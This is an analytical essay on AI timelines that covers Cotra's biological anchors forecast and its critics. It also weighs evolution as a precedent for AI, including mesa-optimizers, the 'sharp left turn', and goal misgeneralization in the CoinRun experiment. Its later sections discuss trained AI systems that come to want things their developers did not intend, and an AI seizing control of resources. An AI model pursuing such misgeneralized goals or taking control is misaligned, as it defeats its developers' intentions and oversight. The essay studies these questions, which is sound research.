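*F* is the computation the model performs for each second of experience, and *P* is its number of parameters. *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of training examples it needs, with *K* and *α* estimated from existing systems. *H*, the effective horizon, is the amount of experience in each example, or roughly how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance.

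Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure of 1988, and assumed that a model would need ten times more. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she estimated that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. With a horizon of 32 seconds, her median corresponds to about 3 × 10^13 examples:

10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^31

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to carry out projects lasting years might have to wait years. Many tasks combine both kinds of skill, and Cotra showed that the mixture matters a great deal. Suppose that skills have horizons of one second, ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years, and that a developer uses a fixed share of the remaining training data on each in turn. If the share is 80%, the average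 horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 in total. Cotra raised the median a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI systems learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She also reduced the probability of any requirement below 10^27, reasoning that companies could already afford training runs of that size and would have earned far more from AI if such runs were enough. This raised the median to 10^28.

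For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed a model with about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the genome, and a horizon of years. She was sceptical of this anchor, partly because mice have genomes of about the same size. By this reasoning, developers could have spent about $2.25 million to train a small system to learn new video games as people do, but nobody had.

Most of the evolution anchor comes from worms. Cotra estimated that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode's, which performs about 10^4 operations a second. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this gives

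10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41

She thought developers could probably improve on natural selection, because natural populations are larger than a search for intelligence needs and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, had used less computation in all its training than animal brains perform in a second. She still left the median at 10^41, partly to keep the calculation simple and partly because she might have underestimated the computation needed for other things, such as simulating the animals' DNA.

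Cotra adjusted the lifetime anchor, but not the evolution anchor, for the efficiency of human methods. A thousandfold adjustment would have lowered the evolution anchor to 10^38, the same as the long-horizon anchor. She explained both decisions, so a reader who disagreed could change them.

The resulting forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*. Cotra also published an aggressive version with a median of about 2040 and a conservative one with a median of about 2090.

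### Turning compute into a date

Cotra turned these requirements into dates by projecting how much developers would spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. These three projections determine effective compute, which doubles if a new method reaches the same capability with half the computation.

GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020. The medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, was about 12 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) higher. At a constant growth factor of *g* a year, the time needed to close such a gap is

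12 × ln 10 / ln *g*

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. The gap closes in about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. The next table repeats the calculation for each anchor, starting from 10^23 operations in 2020.

| Anchor | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
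|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 19 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. Her median is later partly because her model limited growth instead of assuming it was constant. It limited spending on a training run to 1% of the output of the leading economy, and limited how far algorithms could improve. The 10% chance that no anchor was high enough delayed the median further, because she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case.

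### The critics

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the available computing power. He illustrated the problem with a joke law that says the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum.

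Yudkowsky also denied that the amount of computation a brain uses shows how much an AI needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable than comparing their energy only because people know less about how either computes.

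Scaling laws partly answer Yudkowsky's argument, since they make it sensible to plot progress against computation. But they do not show how much computation a system would need to match a person, which the anchors are meant to estimate. His argument is therefore stronger against the choice of threshold than against the use of computation as the driving variable.

He did expect the threshold to be lower than the brain's own computation if developers knew what they were doing. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge amount in parallel. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't always do a long sequence of steps in parallel. This suggests that a well-designed machine could need less computation than a brain, but it doesn't establish how much less or when anyone will design one.

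Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how developers would build transformative AI and how her compute estimates relate to an overall forecast. He was right that her model was more flexible than Moravec's, since it let the required computation fall as knowledge improved and allowed for all the anchors being too low. But Yudkowsky had said that nobody knew how fast the requirement would fall, and including a term for the decline did not resolve that uncertainty.

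In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out but defended the method as a way to set bounds. The evolution anchor is the clearest example. If developers can do at least as well as natural selection, they will have transformative AI by the time they can afford 10^41 operations. This argument does not depend on the median of 2052 being right, but it is little help to a funder deciding whether to prepare for 2030 or 2050.

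The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model just repackaged the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since enough growth makes any requirement affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is useful if we grant that Moore's law will continue. That is fair, though a slowdown in chip progress was always much more likely than a meteor strike.

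Nostalgebraist's more useful remark, made almost as an aside, was that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things". She had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and Nostalgebraist praised her for saying so. A model with many parts can depend mainly on one or two of them, and readers cannot tell which from how much discussion each part gets.

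Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, thought the model was overconfident for a related reason. Cotra gave the required computation a wide probability distribution but used fixed values for how fast computing gets cheaper and how fast algorithms improve. Hobbhahn wanted distributions for these too, and he expected algorithms to improve faster than she assumed.

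### Algorithmic progress

Tom Davidson revised the model in 2023 to let AI systems speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against data for 2020 to 2025 from the research group Epoch AI, and against Epoch's projections from companies' plans. With Epoch's figures, the same model gave 2030.

In his February 2026 account of these revisions, Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson's estimates of spending and the price of computing had been close, but they had ignored the length of training runs, which Epoch found was increasing. They had also expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200%, which means efficiency tripled each year.

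The formula shows roughly how much each error mattered. If Cotra's total was 3.6-fold a year and algorithms contributed 1.3-fold, computation itself must have grown 2.8-fold a year in her forecast. Epoch's figure for computation alone was 3.6-fold, coincidentally the same as Cotra's total.

| Growth in computation | Gain from algorithms | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (expected) | 1.3 (expected) | 22 |
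| 3.6 (Epoch) | 1.3 (expected) | 18 |
| 2.8 (expected) | 3.0 (Epoch) | 13 |
| 3.6 (Epoch) | 3.0 (Epoch) | 12 |

Correcting only the growth in computation saves about four years, while correcting only the algorithms saves about nine. This supports Alexander's verdict.

Cotra took her rate mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation successive designs needed to match AlexNet, a leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

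She then lowered the rate further. Classifying images is a narrow task with a simple score, so many researchers can work directly on improving it. They could not do the same for transformative AI, because it had not been built and might need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. She assumed the computation required would halve every two years for some anchors and every three or three and a half years for others.

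On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between her rate and Epoch's, and the rest comes from the study itself. Alexander points to later research showing that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching a 2012 classifier was easy and researchers had already found most of the large savings, but there was more left to find at the frontier of AI.

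Cotra also limited the total improvement, assuming for the medium-horizon anchor that algorithms could reduce the requirement at most a thousandfold by 2100. A thousandfold reduction takes 20 years at her rate of one halving every two years, but just over six at a threefold gain each year. Someone who corrected the rate and left the limit alone would therefore have algorithmic progress run out in about 2026. The limit hardly affected the early years of Cotra's forecast, but it would seriously distort the corrected one.

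Recent estimates for language models mostly agree with Epoch's figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- to fourfold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. It examines models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed for a given level fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Combined with Epoch's figure for growth in compute, even the lower rate would close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in about seven years. A forecaster starting in 2020 would therefore expect transformative AI in 2027.

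That calculation would misuse MIRI's estimate, which measures how quickly it becomes cheaper to match an existing model's capabilities, including gains from post-training. The first developer to reach a new level has no existing model to match. A forecaster might reasonably use MIRI's figure to estimate when a small company could reproduce today's best model, but dating the first transformative model requires a figure for the frontier.

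Multiplying the two growth rates also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if computation grew more slowly. A group at the University of Chicago doubts this in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The group found that researchers had needed large amounts of computation to develop and test the most important past algorithmic advances. If so, building data centres more slowly would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of computation. On this view, Cotra could have expected the rapid growth in spending she foresaw to speed up algorithmic progress too.

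### The dispute over Alexander's verdict

Alexander thinks the choice of anchors turned out not to matter much, because the highest and lowest cancel out and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. He also suggests that the differences between horizons are tiny compared with the effect of algorithmic progress. But in the table of anchors above, going from the short to the long horizon adds 13 years at the growth Cotra expected. This difference doesn't show in the average because she gave similar weight to the anchors on either side of the middle.

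One critic replied that Alexander had been too lenient with Cotra. If an economist forecasts growth of 2.5% by averaging a sensible estimate with absurd ones on either side, the method is unsound even though the absurd estimates cancel out. The critic thought the number of nematodes in the Earth's past obviously had nothing to do with how much computation an AI needs, and that including it should have made readers distrust the rest of the calculation. This is too harsh on the evolution anchor as a generous upper limit, and Cotra gave it only 10% of the weight. But the agreement between the average and the middle anchor does not show that either is correct.

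Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in each training example, while METR's time horizon is the length of task a finished model can do. Alexander confuses the two when he says that the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and are not yet transformative. Cotra wrote that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. Language models are evidence for that possibility, since they learn largely by predicting the next token and some can now finish tasks that take people days.

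Developers have also not yet used as much effective compute as the short-horizon anchor requires. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations. With algorithms improving threefold a year since 2020, 10^26 operations are equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 in Cotra's forecast, which is above her median for the lifetime anchor but less than a hundredth of her median for the short-horizon anchor.

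The critic and Alexander also disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky expected some new approach to overturn the calculation, and that none had done so by early 2026. The critic points to test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers. Alexander considers this a kink in the trend, too small to count as a new paradigm. Either way, Cotra's variable does not capture it, because she counted only training computation.

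Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive before the 2050s now looks better than Cotra's median. But he gave no date in the essay and argued that nobody could calculate one, so there is less to check. Because Cotra gave numbers, Crox could find out which part of her forecast had gone wrong. Cotra also changed her mind quickly, and in 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

### What Cotra left open and what she fixed

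Cotra discussed alternatives to the anchors at length. She gave each one a weight, said where she thought others could reasonably disagree, and published a spreadsheet where readers could enter their own values. For instance, she gave a 10% chance that none of the anchors would be enough, but thought 25% was defensible.

Algorithmic progress got much less attention. Cotra said that she had done little research on it and that some readers would prefer a faster rate, so the alternative was not strictly hidden, but her probabilities did not include this doubt. Someone who read only the forecast would have seen a wide range of dates, mostly due to uncertainty about how much computation AI needs. Even the aggressive version had a median of 2040, ten years later than the model gives with Epoch's figures.

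Asking other forecasters for their values might not have helped. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with the answers of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, in a 2022 tournament called the XPT. Their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. They also expected spending to double only about every eight years after that, while her model had it doubling every two and a half years. Alexander judges that Cotra was close on spending, so replacing her figures with the superforecasters' would have made the forecast worse.

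Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, has recalled that at the time he changed each value in Cotra's spreadsheet to the one he believed and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people did not admit that the intuition came first if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both may be right, since a spreadsheet can help someone think without showing which values are correct. Evidence about algorithms could show that, and by 2022 Hobbhahn had two more years of it than Cotra had when she chose her rate.

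## Evolution as a precedent for AI

Cotra's evolution anchor uses the history of life to set an upper limit on how much computation AI might need. More often, people use that history as a precedent. They argue that a search process without foresight turned apes into people, and that AI developers now run another search process that produces capable minds, so what happened the first time may happen again. Some conclude that AI's abilities will jump suddenly, and some also conclude that trained systems will want something other than what their developers trained them for.

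### How an analogy projects

To project an analogy, a forecaster must state which part of the known case corresponds to which part of the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes a computer program, Copycat, that solves analogy puzzles with letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *ijk* change in the same way? Most people answer *ijl*, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The rule "replace the last letter with *d*" also describes the original change perfectly, but it gives *ijd*.

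In 1921 John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for the parts of an analogy, and the philosopher Mary Hesse later built on them. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between two cases, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the known case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Those similarities were the positive analogy, and life was in the neutral analogy because nobody knew whether other planets had it.

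Even a long list of similarities doesn't support a conclusion if the similarities have nothing to do with it. Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally related, in the known case, to the feature being projected. She also rejected any analogy in which the new case was known to lack something essential. Paul Bartha (2010) also accepts other connections, such as a strong correlation or a mathematical proof, but he requires the arguer to state the connection and have reason to think it could hold in the new case. Of the similarities on Reid's list, only sunlight has an obvious connection with life on Earth.

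Two people can both meet Bartha's requirement and still disagree if they name different connections, as has happened in the dispute over evolution as a precedent for AI. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that humans outstripped the other apes and that people often want things other than children. They disagree about why, and about what the causes correspond to in AI.

### Brain size and the returns to selection

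Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated several million years ago. The human brain has a volume of about 1,300 cubic centimetres, according to an essay in the journal Inference, and has roughly tripled in size over the last 2.5 million years. It is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same anatomy, but only humans have landed on the Moon.

In their 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky told Hanson that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on brain size or genetic complexity. He noted that the human brain was only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and he saw no sign that it had taken a thousand times as much selection to produce. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show that returns had not diminished. He added that the result sounded publishable if it was new, though journals would want more analysis.

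In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) conceded that the difference in size between human and ape brains "tells us very little", because most of the difference between the species was almost certainly in how their brains work. If quadrupling the size of an ape's brain were enough to make a human, selection could have produced humans much sooner, since the size of an organ can change quickly.

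His better evidence was that brains grew. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If further thinking were of little use, selection would favour using less energy, and brains would shrink. They grew instead, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

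Yudkowsky also argued that strongly diminishing returns should have made the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* slower than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Instead, the earlier step took about 3.2 million years and the later one 1.8 million. He recognized that a sceptic could accuse him of picking convenient fossils, so he added that, if returns diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as many animals are poisonous and none is far more poisonous than all the others.

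Perhaps selection simply worked harder on brains in the human line. Yudkowsky thought this very likely, but he used population genetics to limit how far it could explain the record. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about

2 ln(*N*)/*s*

generations to do so, where *N* is the size of the population. With half a million individuals and an advantage of 3%, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought far less advantage than the one before, evolution would have almost stopped.

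This calculation limits how far the reproductive benefit of each mutation can have fallen. Each mutation's benefit to thinking may have fallen further, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, if people competed to mate with whoever seemed even slightly cleverer. All the evidence also comes from one lineage, and planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers. The 2013 argument makes steeply diminishing returns less likely, but Hanson was right that the record contains too little evidence to measure them.

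A forecaster who accepts the argument still has to decide what in AI corresponds to brain size. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the pair's predictions, notes that the computation used in training doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. If training computation corresponds to brain size, then brain size quadrupled every year. If the number of parameters does, it quadrupled only every two years, because developers who follow Hoffmann's scaling law add data in proportion to parameters, so four times the parameters takes 16 times the computation. Counting each quadrupling as one leap from ape to human, anyone who thought brain size alone explained that leap should have expected eight leaps over the period by the first measure, or four by the second. AI improved a great deal in those years, but by less than either measure implies.

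Yudkowsky concluded instead that better algorithms would matter far more than computing power. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. The scoring finds that he was wrong about this and Hanson was closer, since almost every advance in the period depended on more computation. Algorithms have mattered too, but Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold gain each year describes gradual improvement rather than the sudden leap that the precedent suggested.

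In the evolutionary precedent, one species also left the others behind. Chimpanzees could not inherit the genes that improved human brains, and Yudkowsky similarly expected one AI project's improvements to stay within that project. According to the scoring, such improvements spread easily in practice because most developers have adopted the same basic design. Anyone who projects that one AI will leave all the others behind needs to explain why its improvements would not spread.

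### What selection favoured

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most influential reply to the argument from apes. Ngo (2020) quotes it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. Christiano argued that chimpanzees do not depend on technology, science or accumulated culture to survive, so selection has hardly favoured the skills these require. Simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at these skills, but for millions of years selection did not favour those changes. Passing on knowledge helps a group enormously but barely helps the individual who does it. When the benefits of these skills rose, selection began to favour them, and they improved quickly.

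Christiano argues that optimization tends to bring steady progress on whatever it optimizes, while other measures can jump. Developers try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise without a leap. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah compares this to a student who spends years on physics and then learns abstract algebra very fast. A graph of the student's algebra skill would show a jump, even though their physics had improved steadily.

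Ngo tested Christiano's argument by asking why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 45% chance that the main reason is that selection did not directly favour it, as Christiano's argument requires. He gave a 40% chance that culture is of little use to animals without other human-like abilities, and a 15% chance that it is too complex for them to acquire. If culture becomes useful only after those other abilities develop, AI could also improve suddenly, even if developers steadily pursue usefulness.

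One reason to expect such a threshold is that culture depends on accurate copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill is lost at the first failure, the average number of people in the chain, including the inventor, is

1/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* from 90% to 95% lengthens the chain from 10 people to 20. A reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. A species might learn to pass on fishing long before house-building, so the number of skills it keeps could grow gradually even if each skill crosses a threshold.

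Developers may also overlook simple improvements, as evolution did. Ngo cites AI researchers' dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Modern developers choose a training method, but training determines the details, so they often don't understand why their systems work. If computing power keeps growing while they miss an idea, its eventual discovery could bring a larger jump.

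Ngo put the chance that simple changes would make animals much better at culture at 50%, and the chance that developers would continually pursue all simple, powerful changes at 30%. One reader took Christiano's argument to need both and calculated that Ngo should think it 85% likely to be wrong (1 − 0.5 × 0.3). Another had thought that a yes to the first question would instead support a sudden leap in AI, because if simple changes could transform a chimpanzee, they might also transform a neural network. The readers interpreted the same analogy and estimates differently because the post had not explained clearly enough how simple changes in animals related to the speed of AI progress.

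Ngo replied that by "simple" he meant something that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. As a thought experiment, he also asked whether monkeys bred for progress towards a technological civilization would advance much more smoothly than our ancestors did. Shah thought they would, while Ngo leaned slightly towards no.

Nobody can run that experiment, but developers have been selecting AI systems for usefulness for years. Time horizons on METR's tasks have grown roughly exponentially, with some acceleration but no leap like the one from ape to human. So far this favours Christiano's projection, though it doesn't rule out a later threshold. Ngo points out that the steady progress Christiano projects would be faster than any mainstream forecast. The two projections are equivalent for someone asking whether AI will transform the economy within a few decades, but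 the difference matters to a government that plans to wait for clear warning signs before it acts.

### Culture as the cause

Another explanation is that accumulated knowledge was the main cause. In tests, chimpanzees do nearly as well as human infants on working memory and on understanding physical objects, but much worse at learning by imitation. The archaeological record also suggests that bigger brains alone did not bring better technology. One reader of the 2008 exchange pointed out that the first chipped stone tools and the kind that replaced them each hardly changed for a million years, although brains were growing at the time.

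Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that evolution is not evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of attempts to control it. Each animal's brain starts learning from scratch and takes billions of small learning steps over a lifetime, while selection takes only one step per generation. Almost everything the animal learned is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on what they had learned, their abilities rose very fast, even though their genes had barely changed. Developers do not delete a learner after each step of AI training, so Pope sees no similar loss of learning whose end would cause such a leap. Language models also learn from human writing from the start, whereas the first people capable of learning from writing had none to learn from.

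Yudkowsky had considered the possibility that culture was a one-time gain, and argued both sides. If humans crossed a threshold when they learned to share knowledge, AI should gain nothing by crossing it again. But people share knowledge slowly and badly, while AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another, so humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold. Going from no sharing to 1% might still have brought most of the benefit. Against this, he noted that the printing press seems to have done more for civilization than speech or writing, which is odd if the first step was the important one.

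The copying formula gives a chain of 1,000 at 99.9% accuracy and 20 at 95%. So even people who agree that culture made the difference can make opposite projections, depending on whether they compare culture to the text that AI already learns from or to exact copying between machines.

| What made humans different | Counterpart in AI | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Better brain design | A better algorithm | A small change may bring a sudden leap |
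| Selection began to favour new skills | None, because developers always seek useful skills | Fast progress without a leap |
| Knowledge outlived its owners | Human text, already in the training data | No second leap of this kind |
| Knowledge outlived its owners | Exact copying of skills between machines | Perhaps another leap |

### Reproduction and other wants

The argument about goals draws on a different fact about evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving descendants, but people want food, love, status and many other things, and they invented contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses this example to illustrate a general danger. A search process such as evolution or AI training can produce a mesa-optimizer, which itself plans and pursues goals, and those goals may differ from the criterion the search used to select it.

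This is a claim about what can happen, so one example is enough to support it. Even *the evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 critique, accepts it in that form. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala also does not object to a weaker form of the argument, but rejects a stronger one that people often conflate with it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that an AI's eventual wants would depend on its training in a complicated way that engineers could not foresee and perhaps nobody could predict even in principle. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) paraphrases their reasoning: someone who knows that natural selection shaped a mind can infer little about what it will want in new circumstances. It would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream,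 the calorie-free sweetener sucralose, or sex with contraception, and predicting a trained AI's wants would be just as hard.

In a passage that Sotala quotes, Yudkowsky also notes that people did not stop acting in ways that served reproduction as soon as they took up farming. Contraception and much other technology came late and in one fast burst. He concludes that an AI might similarly behave as its developers intended until it became capable enough to have new options.

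Sotala replies that the argument misdescribes what selection did. Fitness measures how strongly selection acts, but in any given environment selection acts on particular traits, such as enjoying sex. People still enjoy sex, so if the analogy holds, AI systems should be much more likely to keep doing what training selected them for. Yudkowsky counts contraception as a break with the goal of having children, while on Sotala's account it leaves the selected trait intact. To apply either reading to AI, we would have to know whether a developer's intention is more like having children or enjoying sex.

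### The genome as weights or as code

Both Hubinger's team and the book treat natural selection as the counterpart of a training run. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, instead compares a lifetime's learning to the training run, and the genome to the code that programmers write, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In his view, evolution corresponds at most to the search for good architectures and settings before training, and the adult brain corresponds to the weights of a trained model.

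Some critics object that developers train AI with gradient descent, not natural selection. Gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces error. This difference matters less than it seems, because repeated mutation and selection approximates gradient descent when the steps are very small. The more serious difference is in what the process adjusts. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that evolution could shape minds only indirectly, through the genome, while developers train the whole system directly.

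Evolution could control what the brain learned only indirectly. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, or six billion bits, and the brain has about 10^14 connections. Even if every gene concerned the brain, there would be about one bit for every 17,000 connections. Genes can set up a learning process and some innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar, but they cannot specify what an adult will know. *The evolution argument sucks* adds that an abstract goal such as spreading one's genes would be nearly impossible to write into a genome so that every adult reliably held it. Evolution's failure to instill such a goal is therefore weak evidence about training, which can adjust each connection.

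A third analogy appeared in replies to the 2025 book. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares training to the work of a breeder, who chooses which traits to favour.

| Known case | Selection as training | Lifetime as training | Breeding as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training run | Architecture search | Training run, with a breeder choosing the traits |
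| Genome | Weights | Code, including the reward rules | Weights |
| Learning within a lifetime | Learning from a prompt after training | Training run | Learning from a prompt after training |
| Adult brain | The model at work | Weights | The model at work |
| Goals of the trained system | May be things that merely went along with high scores | Grow out of whatever training rewarded | Match the chosen traits, with side effects |

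The lesson for AI depends on whether training is compared to natural selection or to a person's lifetime. Ice cream did not exist when our ancestors evolved, so if selection is the training run, a liking for ice cream is a trained goal misfiring in a new environment, and developers should worry about what their system will want after training. If a lifetime is the training run, people learned to like ice cream by eating and enjoying it, and they came to want exactly what had rewarded them. In that case, developers should avoid rewarding their system for anything they don't want it to seek.

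Even on the second view, human goals are not simply copies of the brain's rewards, since many adults refuse drugs they know they would enjoy. Byrnes himself does not think that matching the genome with code implies that advanced AI will be safe. A developer would still have to choose rewards that lead to the intended goals, and nobody has specified the rewards that make a child grow up kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the difference between gradient descent and natural selection, which their *Resources for Chapter 4* lists among the questions the chapter covers. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, a character defends evolution as the only example of an outer search that produced general intelligence. That is a reason to study evolution, but a single example cannot show which of its features mattered. The optimist objects that she had hoped for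 evidence about AI but was given an analogy she had been hearing for fifteen years.

Others use the differences from evolution to predict that AI will be harmless. *The selfish machine* points out that natural selection produced both humans and gorillas, and asks why an AI, which natural selection did not produce, would want to dominate anyone. This is a fair reply to someone who expects AI to inherit animal drives, but it does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that an AI with almost any strange goal would have reasons to take control of resources.

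### Whether people are a failure of selection

Before using human evolution as a precedent for AI, a forecaster has to decide how it turned out. Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* proposes scoring the outcome by the number of copies of human genes. The feared outcome for AI is total failure, in which humanity dies out and the score is zero. By the equivalent measure for evolution, humans are a great success, with more than eight billion people alive compared with only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

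*The evolution argument sucks* calls humans partly "aligned" with natural selection, since most people want a future with many people like themselves in it. It also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because our ancestors would have had less time for the activities that led to industry. One reader replied that nobody could measure this, and the author agreed that it was the most speculative part of the case. The reader also observed that people have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, so whether to call them aligned is a matter of interpretation.

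For AI, the two ways of scoring are useful for different questions. Cannell's count might reassure a company that wants to know whether a model will do useful work on average, but it is less help to anyone worried about how a system would behave with much more power than it has now. Birth rates have fallen in many countries as people have become richer and gained more control over their lives, which fits Yudkowsky's account of a late break. But the rates may recover, since past population growth did not continue indefinitely either.

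### Breeding and its side effects

Christiano already preferred animal breeding as a comparison before the book appeared. He argued that humans bred for friendliness and obedience would probably be friendly and obedient across the range of behaviour we see today. He thought it plausible that the method would eventually break down at abilities far beyond those of current humans.

In 2025 a staff member at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, offered the tiger as a counterexample. Tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left their colour free to vary in ways deer don't notice. Developers might likewise train a system that passes every test they know how to set but is strange in some way nobody tests. Deliberate breeding has side effects too, such as the breathing problems of pugs bred for flat faces.

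A critic replied that neural networks vary less freely than this suggests, because training tends to find simple solutions. The pessimist would therefore have to show that the simplest system that passes the tests would have bad goals, not just that countless different systems would pass. The critic also thought developers had far more control than breeders, because developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, while nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. The staff member accepted that the preference for simplicity was real, but not that it was strong enough to solve the problem.

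Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* raises the question of how far the book's inference extends. Future people will also grow up in circumstances unlike any that shaped us. If nobody can predict what a mind will want outside the conditions that formed it, this applies to our descendants as well as to AI.

### Evidence from trained systems

*The evolution argument sucks* argues that direct evidence about how AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations should by now outweigh any broad analogy. In 2015, its author expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have obvious goals, because intelligent animals do. Chatbots then learned to hold intelligent conversations while showing little sign of goals, though systems that work for days on a task show more.

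In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Training had adjusted the agent's weights directly, with no genome in between, and the agent still pursued something other than what its designers had in mind. So Pope's and Byrnes's objections to the analogy with evolution do not remove the danger that Hubinger's team described.

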